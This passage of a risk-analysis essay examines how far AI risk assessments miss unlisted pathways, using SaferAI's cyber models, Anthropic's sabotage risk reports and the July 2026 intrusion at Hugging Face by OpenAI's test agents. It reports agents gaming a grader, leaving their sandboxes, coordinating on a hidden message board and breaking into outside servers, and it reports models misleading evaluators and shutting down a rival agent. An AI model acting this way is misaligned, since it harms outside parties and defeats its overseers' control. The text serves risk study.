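Other simplifications probably make the estimates too high. The researchers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, with no safeguards, and they don't account for how defenders might use AI in response.

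The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the loss. The spread of the results reflects how unsure the experts are about the factors they were asked about. It does not allow for missing scenarios, so a narrow spread would not mean that the list was nearly complete.

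### The results, and how far the experts disagreed

For seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. Phishing by amateurs showed the largest proportional increase. The estimates rose further for a hypothetical AI system that could solve even the hardest of the chosen tasks. The researchers found no consistent tendency for AI to help either unskilled or skilled attackers more. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase overall.

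In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, AI appeared to reduce the loss. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues think part of the decrease came from the way the simulated experts gave their ranges. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the researchers fit a curve with the mean

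(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Suppose the baseline for some quantity is most likely 10 but could be anywhere from 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. If a simulated expert then estimates that with AI the most likely value is 12, with a range from 6 to 18, the mean is 12. The best guess has gone up, but the mean has fallen by about half because the new range no longer includes the very high values. So the count of seven out of nine partly depends on how a language model expresses uncertainty.

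The simulated experts can be compared with real ones only in the ransomware scenario. The two groups' probabilities were close, differing by less than 6 per cent on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower figures for quantities such as the number of attackers, by up to 70 per cent. When the researchers multiplied the estimates together, the human experts' figures produced a much larger increase in total loss, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same is true of the other eight scenarios, their results are too low, but nobody has asked human experts about them. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a more rigorous way to evaluate simulated panels, cites earlier work in which such panels' ratings correlated only moderately with people's.

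The human experts also disagreed with each other, especially about quantities and about the more capable AI systems. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from everyone else's, but for others the two were almost unrelated (the correlation ran from 0.08 to 0.8). One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline, perhaps because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

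Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They call the results illustrative, and think the results can help with comparisons, such as judging which defences to improve first.

### The share that the models leave out

Suppose that the listed scenarios together carry an expected loss of L, and that a share r of the total risk is unlisted. L is then the remaining share, 1 − r, of the total, so

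total risk = L / (1 − r)

| Unlisted share, r | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | L |
| 20% | 1.25L |
| 50% | 2L |
| 80% | 5L |
| 95% | 20L |

The total becomes more sensitive to r as r grows. Raising r from 0 to 10 per cent adds about a ninth to the total, but raising it from 80 to 90 per cent doubles it.

The nine models don't determine r. An analyst could ask the experts to estimate it, but people tend to give too little weight to whatever a list leaves out. An analyst also can't use the factor of 5 from the early Space Shuttle, which would correspond to an r of 80 per cent, because it came from dangers that NASA knew about and had underestimated.

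Murray and colleagues say that they often had to narrow a scenario to make it accurate, and that covering much more of the risk would take many more risk models. In the methodology paper, they say that decisions about releasing an AI model require risk models that represent a large enough part of the risk, but also that they had to sacrifice some breadth for depth. They don't claim to have calculated the total risk or say how much of it the nine scenarios represent.

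It might seem that comparisons are safe even if r is unknown, because a missing share cancels out when we divide one total by another. That is true only if r stays the same. Suppose that without AI the listed scenarios cost $10 billion a year and the unlisted ones $2.5 billion, so that r is 20 per cent. AI then doubles the listed losses to $20 billion and multiplies the unlisted ones by ten, to $25 billion:

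| | Listed | Unlisted | Total | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion | 20% |
| With AI | $20 billion | $25 billion | $45 billion | 56% |

An analyst who looks only at the listed scenarios concludes that AI has doubled the risk, when AI has actually multiplied it by 3.6. Such an underestimate is most likely if AI is especially good at finding attacks that nobody has listed.

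Murray and colleagues call an entirely novel AI-enabled threat an "unknown unknown". They say that modelling one would require a different method from their own, but they don't describe it.

Jackson and colleagues compare SaferAI's method with one that uses a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them) to judge whether AI-enabled cyber threats have crossed a threshold that should trigger action. The second method doesn't require the analyst to describe each attack in detail. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) includes "novel/expert attack creation" as one element of a threshold, meaning that a model can devise new or sophisticated attacks that a skilled human attacker would recognise as effective. Evaluators can test for that ability without knowing in advance what the attacks will be. But a model that passes such a test might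 add 1 per cent to the total risk or multiply it by ten, so a pass is a sign that r may be growing but can't be used to calculate it.

### The case for giving numbers anyway

SaferAI's researchers argue that published numbers let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". When the nine experts estimated the number of ransomware groups, they found a specific disagreement that someone could investigate. Some thought AI would bring in many new criminals. Others replied that the main barrier was not technical, since the LockBit gang, for example, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

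The researchers also tested whether a reviewer would notice wrong numbers. They gave a cybersecurity expert a model with 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and warned him that it might contain false values. For example, they had raised the chance of running malicious code on the victim's machines from 50 to 85 per cent, and he suggested 60. He also objected to the other two. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer and three false numbers, and it covered only whether he could correct the numbers he was shown. The researchers could repeat the experiment with a step or a whole scenario removed, to see whether reviewers notice the gap.

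The argument for giving numbers is good, and it also applies to attack methods the models don't list. The researchers set the leak terms, which would cover those methods, to zero, so their experts had no estimate to dispute. If each model had a line for "any other method", with a figure and a reason, one expert could say 5 per cent and another 50. Both figures might be inaccurate, but readers would see how much the total depends on them.

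Numerical estimates can also be checked against events. Murray and colleagues say in the methodology paper that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage, and yearly estimates of real losses show no effect, that is strong evidence against the model. One of their ransomware models predicts a large rise in the number of attacks per group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and they expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to see.

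### Starting from the total instead

An analyst could also start with recorded losses from all cyber attacks instead of the list, since these in principle include losses from paths that nobody has classified. If cyber crime cost $500 billion in one year (an invented figure) and the analyst's scenarios accounted for $100 billion of it, r was 80 per cent for that year.

Records of damage from cyber crime are a weak basis for estimating r, the share of damage that the scenarios miss. Murray and colleagues put the damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but the title of the article they cite for this says it could reach $1.2 to $1.5 trillion by the end of 2025. If the scenarios account for $100 billion, r would be 67 per cent for a true total of $300 billion and 92 per cent for a total of $1.2 trillion. Victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations, and can't report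 those they never detect. A stolen aircraft design may never appear as a loss in dollars. Jackson and colleagues report that sources differ widely on damage in particular, which makes it hard to check risk models against the past.

Recorded losses are also a poor guide to rare disasters. If no cyber attack has yet blacked out a large part of the American grid, the record contains no losses from that scenario, however likely it is next year, but SaferAI's list includes it. A scenario list is therefore better than recorded losses for disasters that somebody has imagined but that haven't happened. Recorded losses are still better for the many ordinary attacks that nobody has modeled.

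Neither covers a change in what attackers can do. To project the $500 billion forward, the analyst has to multiply it by an estimate of uplift. If AI doubled the listed losses in SaferAI's models, the projected total would be $1 trillion. That figure is more complete than twice $100 billion, but it assumes that AI increases losses from unlisted attacks by the same factor, and it still omits attacks that were impossible before AI.

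The analyst could instead wait and watch the total. A small effect would be hard to see because losses already vary a lot from year to year. According to Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, ransomware payments reached a record of more than $1 billion in 2023, then fell by 36 per cent the next year. Jackson and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how far AI contributed to an incident, and that as more attackers use it, there will be less data on attacks without it. If the total did rise faster than the models predicted, the analyst still couldn't tell whether listed attacks had become worse or new ones had appeared. To find out, someone would have to sort each year's incidents by whether they fit one of the nine scenarios, and add up the losses from those that don't. This would give an estimate of r for the past year, based on the attacks that victims had detected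 and reported.

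## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports: listing the ways a model could cause harm

SaferAI's risk models cover people who use AI to attack others. Since 2025, Anthropic has also assessed the harm its models could do without anyone asking them to. For example, a model that helps with safety research might deliberately do the work badly so that a later, more dangerous model passes its tests. Anthropic defines sabotage risk as the risk that a model's misaligned actions, meaning ones that go against its developer's intentions, contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 leaves out scenarios in which people's intentional harmful actions play a central role.

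### Four lists in ten months

Anthropic (2025) began with a pilot on Claude Opus 4. No decision depended on it, because the model was below the capability threshold at which Anthropic expected to need such an assessment. According to Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people. It produced nine "representative" pathways to catastrophic harm. The number has changed since:

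| Published | Models assessed | Listed pathways |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 9 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased model | 8 |

The eight pathways in August were:

- broad sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) on safety research
- targeted undermining of safety research
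- backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models
- poisoning the training data of future models
- self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the company and runs elsewhere
- a persistent rogue deployment inside the company
- sabotage of research at other large AI developers
- sabotage of decisions in major governments

Anthropic's April list ended with the rogue deployment. It had no separate entries for sabotage at other developers or in governments, although both were on the February list. Perhaps Anthropic dropped these entries because it was offering Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners. Both lists also had a short catch-all section called "Other pathways".

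The overall ratings are given in words rather than numbers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic used almost the same words for Opus 4.6. In August 2026 it raised the rating from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic had seen Mythos 5 mislead evaluators about the quality of its work and, in one experiment, shut down a competing agent.

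The change shows which way Anthropic thinks the risk has moved, but readers can't tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Sherman Kent's colleagues had the same problem with the phrase "serious possibility".

### A term for everything else

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also covers automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons. Its misalignment section starts from a sum:

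total expected harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through any other pathway + harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose

The middle term covers ways of causing harm that are not on the list. SaferAI's models had no such term. The last term covers some of the human wrongdoing that the Opus 4.6 assessment excluded, such as an employee planting a backdoor in a model.

Anthropic then divides the harm through the eight pathways by type of misalignment. The first type is already known to Anthropic, the second is unknown and pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour almost everywhere, and the third is unknown but appears only in particular contexts. For each type, the expected harm depends on how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Anthropic rates each factor in words. For known misalignment, it rates the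 likelihood of misalignment as high, because it has seen examples, and the other two factors as low.

Anthropic argues that the middle term is small in a section headed "Threat modeling is sufficient", which takes up about two of the report's 186 pages. The argument is essentially that the staff thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe, that these eight pathways cover what they could think of, and that they have a strong case against each. The first two points describe the effort that went into the list, and the third concerns only the pathways on it. A team could sincerely make all three points and still have overlooked a ninth pathway, just as the students in the car experiment overlooked most of what was missing.

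In the part on biological weapons, Anthropic did treat a surprise as evidence about what else it might have missed. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that from May 2025, a technical setting meant for internal use switched off the biological weapons filters on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers, and stopped the system from recording alerts. The gap lasted eleven months and affected about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic checked them and found no clearly worrying misuse, but it concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were more likely than it had thought. It raised its risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

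This is a better way to learn from a surprise than Kaplan and Garrick's count of unlisted accidents, which always returns to zero.

### Capping all the paths at once

An argument that deals with pathways one at a time can't cover a pathway that nobody has listed. But if every path to catastrophe requires some condition C, such as a persistent harmful goal or a particular capability, then

P(catastrophe) ≤ P(C)

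Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of having a persistent harmful goal, and its actions can't cause a catastrophe without one. The probability of catastrophe through all pathways combined is then at most 1 per cent, however many of them are listed. In the pilot, Anthropic made general claims about the model that work partly in this way. It found them reassuring but not sufficient on their own, so it also went through the pathways.

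The cap depends on C really being necessary. Suppose we are only 90 per cent sure of that, and let q be the chance of catastrophe if C turns out not to be necessary. If the chance of C is 1 per cent either way, then

P(catastrophe) ≤ 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × q

| Chance of catastrophe if C is not necessary (q) | Cap on the total |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 2.9% |
| 100% | 10.9% |

Only the last row gives a bound without further judgement, and that bound is almost eleven times the original 1 per cent. To use any other row, an analyst has to estimate the risk from undescribed paths that don't involve C. This is the catch-all category again, although only a tenth of its value now counts towards the total. To lower the bound to 2 per cent without estimating q, the analyst would have to be 99 per cent sure that C is necessary.

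A broader condition is more certain to be necessary but also more likely to be met. By definition, every path Anthropic is assessing requires some kind of misalignment. Anthropic has already observed misalignment in its models, so this condition would cap the risk at close to 100 per cent. A persistent harmful goal is much less likely, but it is less clear that every catastrophe requires one.

In 2026, Anthropic gave a reason for doubt when it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, as well as the models'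 motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task".

A model can have both faults without a persistent goal of causing harm. These break-ins were far from catastrophic, and a long campaign against people trying to stop it may well require such a goal. But ruling out unauthorised break-ins because Claude had no such goal would have been a mistake.

### Evidence that can fail all at once

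Most of the general argument in the August report relies on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which Anthropic defines as the ability to deliberately undermine the methods it uses to check what a model is doing. If a model lacks this ability, the absence of any sign of severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none.

Anthropic uses this reasoning to conclude that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It has four supporting arguments:

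- Earlier models, trained in similar ways, showed no such misalignment.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the results were easy to notice. (Anthropic became less confident about this argument after OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.)
- The training of these particular models would probably have revealed it.
- Tests of the finished models did not find it.

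Anthropic calls such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on the strength of any one of these arguments, so the stronger conclusion comes from combining them. How much the combination adds depends on whether the arguments can fail together. Suppose that a severely misaligned model would escape each kind of evidence one time in three. If the four are independent, it escapes all of them one time in 81, or 1.2 per cent of the time. Now suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance that such a model is good enough at evading oversight to escape all four at once. The chance that it goes unnoticed is then

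0.05 + 0.95 × 1/81 ≈ 6.2%

This is five times as high, and adding more arguments of the same kind could never bring it below 5 per cent. The invented nuclear plant had a similar weakness, because one flood could disable both the power line and the generator.

Anthropic acknowledges this danger when it lists the limitations of its analysis. It says covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and could change suddenly as models grow. Models may also recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some misalignment that appears only in particular contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

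### What reviewers questioned

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI systems, has reviewed Anthropic's assessments since the pilot. It agreed that the catastrophic sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but it disagreed with Anthropic's argument on one point, and this slightly reduced its confidence. It also recommended more tests and better tracking of incidents.

METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 report and accepted its risk rating of "very low but not negligible". It considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic supplied an updated version on 3 March, but METR repeated both reservations word for word in its second review.

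METR's evidence from public use now looks weaker. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three break-ins. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, and found a fourth break-in in them. An early version of Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January, before either of METR's reviews, and nobody had noticed for about seven months. This happened in a test, not in public use, so what METR had written was still correct. But part of the reason no incidents were known in early 2026 is that nobody had looked in the right transcripts.

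Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic first stage passed 9.2 million of them to Claude for review, and the search found the same four cases and no others that were as serious. This is much stronger evidence than the first search provided, if Claude can be trusted to report accurately on Claude's behavior.

Anthropic relied on a model in a similar way when it had Mythos 5 review the misalignment section before publication. The model had access to internal messages, confidential documents and source code, and took 24 minutes. Clubic reports that it called the section honest and broadly accurate, but objected that one passage was more reassuring than the facts supported. The passage mentioned a mechanism for excluding data, which had repeatedly failed for a collection of alignment research. The praise is weak evidence, because a model with strong covert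 capabilities could have written the same thing. The objection is more useful because staff can check it.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* makes the clearest outside criticism about a neglected pathway. It describes the risk that misalignment could arise while a model is in use and spread across its running copies. Anthropic discussed this possibility for Mythos Preview, and Redwood Research largely agreed with the analysis. But the discussion seemed ad hoc, and none of Anthropic's later sections on the overall risk referred to it. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model didn't mention the possibility.

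This pathway also weakens the case for the 1 per cent cap. Tests before release can show only that a model probably lacks a harmful goal at that point. If it can acquire one later, the cap has to hold for the whole period of use, and the tests alone are not enough to support that.

Reviewers have worked under different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the August document, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication but redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Still, reviewers who see only the developer's account can spot a weak argument more easily than a missing fact, such as the January break-in.

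### When the model has the capability

The argument that a model lacks the capability to cause harm is often called an inability argument. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from the control argument that safeguards would prevent harm even from a capable model, and the alignment argument that the model is unlikely to attempt harm.

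Developers also use inability arguments to address misuse risks. In 2024 Goemans, Buhl and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model can't help with serious cyber attacks. The developer describes how a model might add to the risk and bases test tasks on those descriptions. If the model fails the tasks, the developer argues that it lacks the capabilities needed for those attacks.

Such an argument covers unlisted attacks only if they require the same capabilities. Suppose all the tasks involve finding flaws in software, and the model fails every one. This would be good evidence against any attack that depends on the model finding a flaw, including attacks nobody has thought of, but not against a fraud in which the model imitates a manager's voice. The template therefore also starts from a list of scenarios, but one good test can rule out many attacks the developer didn't list.

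Once a model passes the tests, its developer can hardly argue that it is incapable of serious attacks. In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at Critical, the highest level on its scale of cyber capability, so OpenAI's case has to rest on safeguards and on limits to who can use the full capabilities.

Anthropic had already made this change in June. In its documentation for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had tested on cyber tasks, far ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development. Anthropic says Fable 5 performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because the older model answers instead when Fable 5's filters detect a cyber request. An attacker has to get past those filters to use the stronger capabilities.

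Misusing Fable 5 still requires getting past its filters, but filters are a less dependable safeguard than a model's inability to find flaws. That inability hinders every attacker who relies on the model to find them, whereas one person who finds a way past the filters can share it with everyone else. Estimating the chance that someone will do so raises all the same difficulties as Anthropic's public jailbreaking contest.

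Inability arguments can also become doubtful before they fail. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns a similar judgement about models that speed up AI research. METR had extensive access to non-public data for this review, but not for its review of the misalignment section. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

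Bowman says that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring, and that the usual capability, alignment and control arguments proved inadequate for them in the pilot. In his view, if no single condition for harm is both clearly necessary and clearly absent, a developer has to combine several weaker arguments and go back to examining pathways to harm one at a time.

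### Promises to look for unlisted risks

A developer that relies on a list of pathways could at least commit to searching for new ones. Stelling and colleagues looked for such commitments in December 2025, when they scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers, which are the companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

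Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. On identifying unknown risks, every developer scored between 0 and 10 per cent, where 0 means that a framework doesn't mention the subject and 10 means that it barely acknowledges it. Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for finding risks outside its existing categories or made a real commitment to update its risk models with what its red teams found.

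The scores measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in 2022 but received no credit for it because its framework didn't include the practice. GPT-Red is also a search for new attacks, regardless of what OpenAI's framework promises. The researchers scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, so the results don't reflect the February 2026 rewrite or the risk reports that followed it.

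A company could improve its score on most subjects by copying its competitors. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. But it would score no more than 10 per cent on unknown risks, because no competitor has a good commitment to copy.

The wording of these frameworks now has legal consequences. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Under this rule, a company could be fined for not searching for new kinds of risk only if its framework promised that it would.

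## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Comparing this event with what AI developers had written down beforehand is a better test of a scenario list than asking how carefully it was prepared.

Both companies published accounts of the intrusion, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside one, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had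 taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and say they can't rule out that it misled them. Their counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their account of the agents' motives.

### From a missing file to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to attack a program through one specified flaw. The model proves it has succeeded by obtaining a secret piece of text called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, or isolated computers, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package store inside OpenAI's network.

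The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the package store on 12 May, asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began to reply. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access around then. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and said there was no need to stop it.

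In early July the agents' traffic crashed the store. Security staff found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff rebuilt the store, fixed the flaw the agents had used to gain control, and let cyber tests resume on 7 July. By the next day, agents were using the same store to reach the internet again.

That evening one agent started a new message board by creating folders in the store and writing its messages as their names. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on this board by 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Only a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board.

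On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them. The next day, agents uploaded doctored datasets that made Hugging Face's servers leak secrets and then run the agents' commands. The agents ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem connected to the tests, according to Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*.

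Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July. Three days later, it described the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, after another alert led its staff to stolen Hugging Face credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part.

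### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) reported early on that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report also says they were trying to find the solutions online.

Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face to how their grader worked. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without attacking anything, but they had read in the ExploitGym paper that the grader would also check how they had obtained it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for a general method of fooling the grader.

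Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when recruitment peaked. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the grader to be the main motive for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail, and the two motives overlap, since another agent's transcript might contain both a solution and signs of how the grader worked.

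A developer who expects agents to steal answers will lock the answers away, but that would not have stopped these agents, which had already calculated the flags and wanted to make them look honestly earned. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to get past. They could have submitted the calculated flags for full marks, so the attack gained them nothing.

Many agents also helped others to their own detriment. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that the rest could learn from the result, and one coordinating agent had others recruit volunteers for such experiments. Many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task's scope. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack took part in it.

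### What people had foreseen

We can judge the earlier documents by how much detail they gave on each of four points: the type of harm, who causes it, why, and by what path. This is more useful than asking whether they included a broad category that covers the event, because anyone can find one after the event has happened.

OpenAI had foreseen this type of harm. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, it tracked cybersecurity as one of its main risks. The highest cybersecurity level was for a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to OpenAI's technical report, though it was written after the event, the sandbox controls were meant to prevent unauthorised outbound network activity and the use of prohibited destinations.

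OpenAI had partly foreseen this kind of attacker. Its framework listed "long-range autonomy" as a subject for research, meaning a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyber attack, without human direction, but OpenAI had set no threshold for it. Anthropic's list of April 2026 included a model operating without permission inside the company and a model copying itself out, but neither entry describes test agents that attack another company without copying themselves out. Hugging Face said the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. At the time, it thought the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. An AI system did carry out the attack, as forecast, but Hugging Face had not guessed that the agents came from a developer's own tests.

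The motive had a close precedent. In September 2024 OpenAI published a system card, a document describing a new model's tests and risks, for its o1 model. In one test, o1 was given a hacking task that was impossible because the target program had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the testing system, used it to start a modified copy of the target, and read out the flag. OpenAI presented this as an example of a model gathering more resources when its goal proved impossible. The agents in 2026 did the same on a far larger scale. But the o1 case involved one agent in one test, and nothing in the system card suggested that hundreds of agents would adopt each other's goals.

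The sources describe no earlier scenario that follows the agents' path from a shared package store to a message board to another company's servers. But some people at OpenAI knew about parts of it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. One team had seen agents using the board in May, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the security incident in July did not recognize the significance of this activity.

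| Level | Written down earlier | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | Attacks on outside computers | Little |
| Who acts | A model working without human direction | A developer's test agents, acting as a group |
| Why | Cheating on an impossible test | Agents taking on each other's goals |
| Path | Controls against unauthorised network access | The package store as message board and exit, then the attack on Hugging Face |

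So an analyst in June 2026 could have written "a model breaks out of a test and attacks another company" and been right, but would have had difficulty giving it a probability. An analyst who considered one agent, one sandbox and the flaws known at the time would probably have chosen a very low number. The flood at the invented nuclear plant was similar.

One of the investigators, giving her personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the event "an absolutely wild incident". Her reaction fits with the matches in the table, because someone can expect AI agents to cheat and still be astonished by how they do it.

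### Ordinary flaws and 700 agents

A commenter on Hugging Face's website argued that human red teams had already used every technique the attack needed. Much of the evidence supports this. The agents used leaked credentials, servers that trusted the files they were given, and accounts with more rights than they needed, all of which have worried security staff for decades. OpenAI also says that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions".

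The flaws were of ordinary kinds, but several were unknown to the software's makers. Willison notes that the release notes for the package store's next version credit OpenAI with finding eight separate flaws. A capable human could probably have found each of them, but nobody had reported them, so a list of kinds of flaw would have covered them but a list of known flaws would not.

The combination of steps, the agents' persistence and the number of agents are harder to find on any earlier list. One agent found the credentials and the trick with the doctored dataset, a second repeated the trick and posted it on the board, and a third got the servers to run commands. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it were very long-lived. They add that the difficulty of those milestones is hard to judge,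 and that coordination also distracted the agents and caused conflicts between them.

An invented example shows how much sharing can matter. Suppose an attack has four steps, and each agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of working out any given step. An agent on its own completes all four with a probability of

0.005⁴ ≈ 6 in 10 billion

If 700 agents all try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is still less than one in two million. Now suppose that whatever one agent finds, all the others can use. The chance that at least one of the 700 solves a given step is

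1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 97 per cent

and the chance that the group gets through all four steps is 0.97⁴, or about 89 per cent. The steps and the agents' abilities are the same in both cases. An analyst who multiplied the four probabilities for a typical attacker, as SaferAI's models do, would have had a complete list of steps and still been wrong by a factor of more than a million.

The example exaggerates the effect, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and fail in the same places. If all 700 agents were stuck on the same step, sharing would not help them. But the real agents had different tasks and budgets, and the order of their discoveries suggests that sharing was important. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, and within hours of that confirmation over 90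 per cent were.

The agents' persistence also affected what they did. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. A person with an impossible task would usually give up or complain to whoever had set it, but OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and had rewarded some of the improper shortcuts it took during training.

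### Counting outcomes instead of paths

Other testers had similar trouble in 2026. Wijk and colleagues mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI described incidents involving the UK AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic also had four break-ins during tests.

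The UK institute, a government body that tests AI models, also provided a count. Of 122 runs of a cyber test, 10 contained unsanctioned actions:

10 / 122 ≈ 8.2 per cent

If the runs were independent and equally likely to include an unsanctioned action, the 95 per cent interval for that chance is about 4 to 14 per cent per run. Even at 4 per cent, someone who carries out 50 more runs has an 87 per cent chance of seeing at least one unsanctioned action.

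The testers could get this figure without predicting how an agent might misbehave, as long as they had a rule for deciding whether it had. If an agent leaves its sandbox by a route nobody has thought of, the run counts the same as an escape by a familiar route. A count of outcomes therefore includes the unlisted routes, just as a company's yearly count of intrusions includes attacks by methods it had never heard of.

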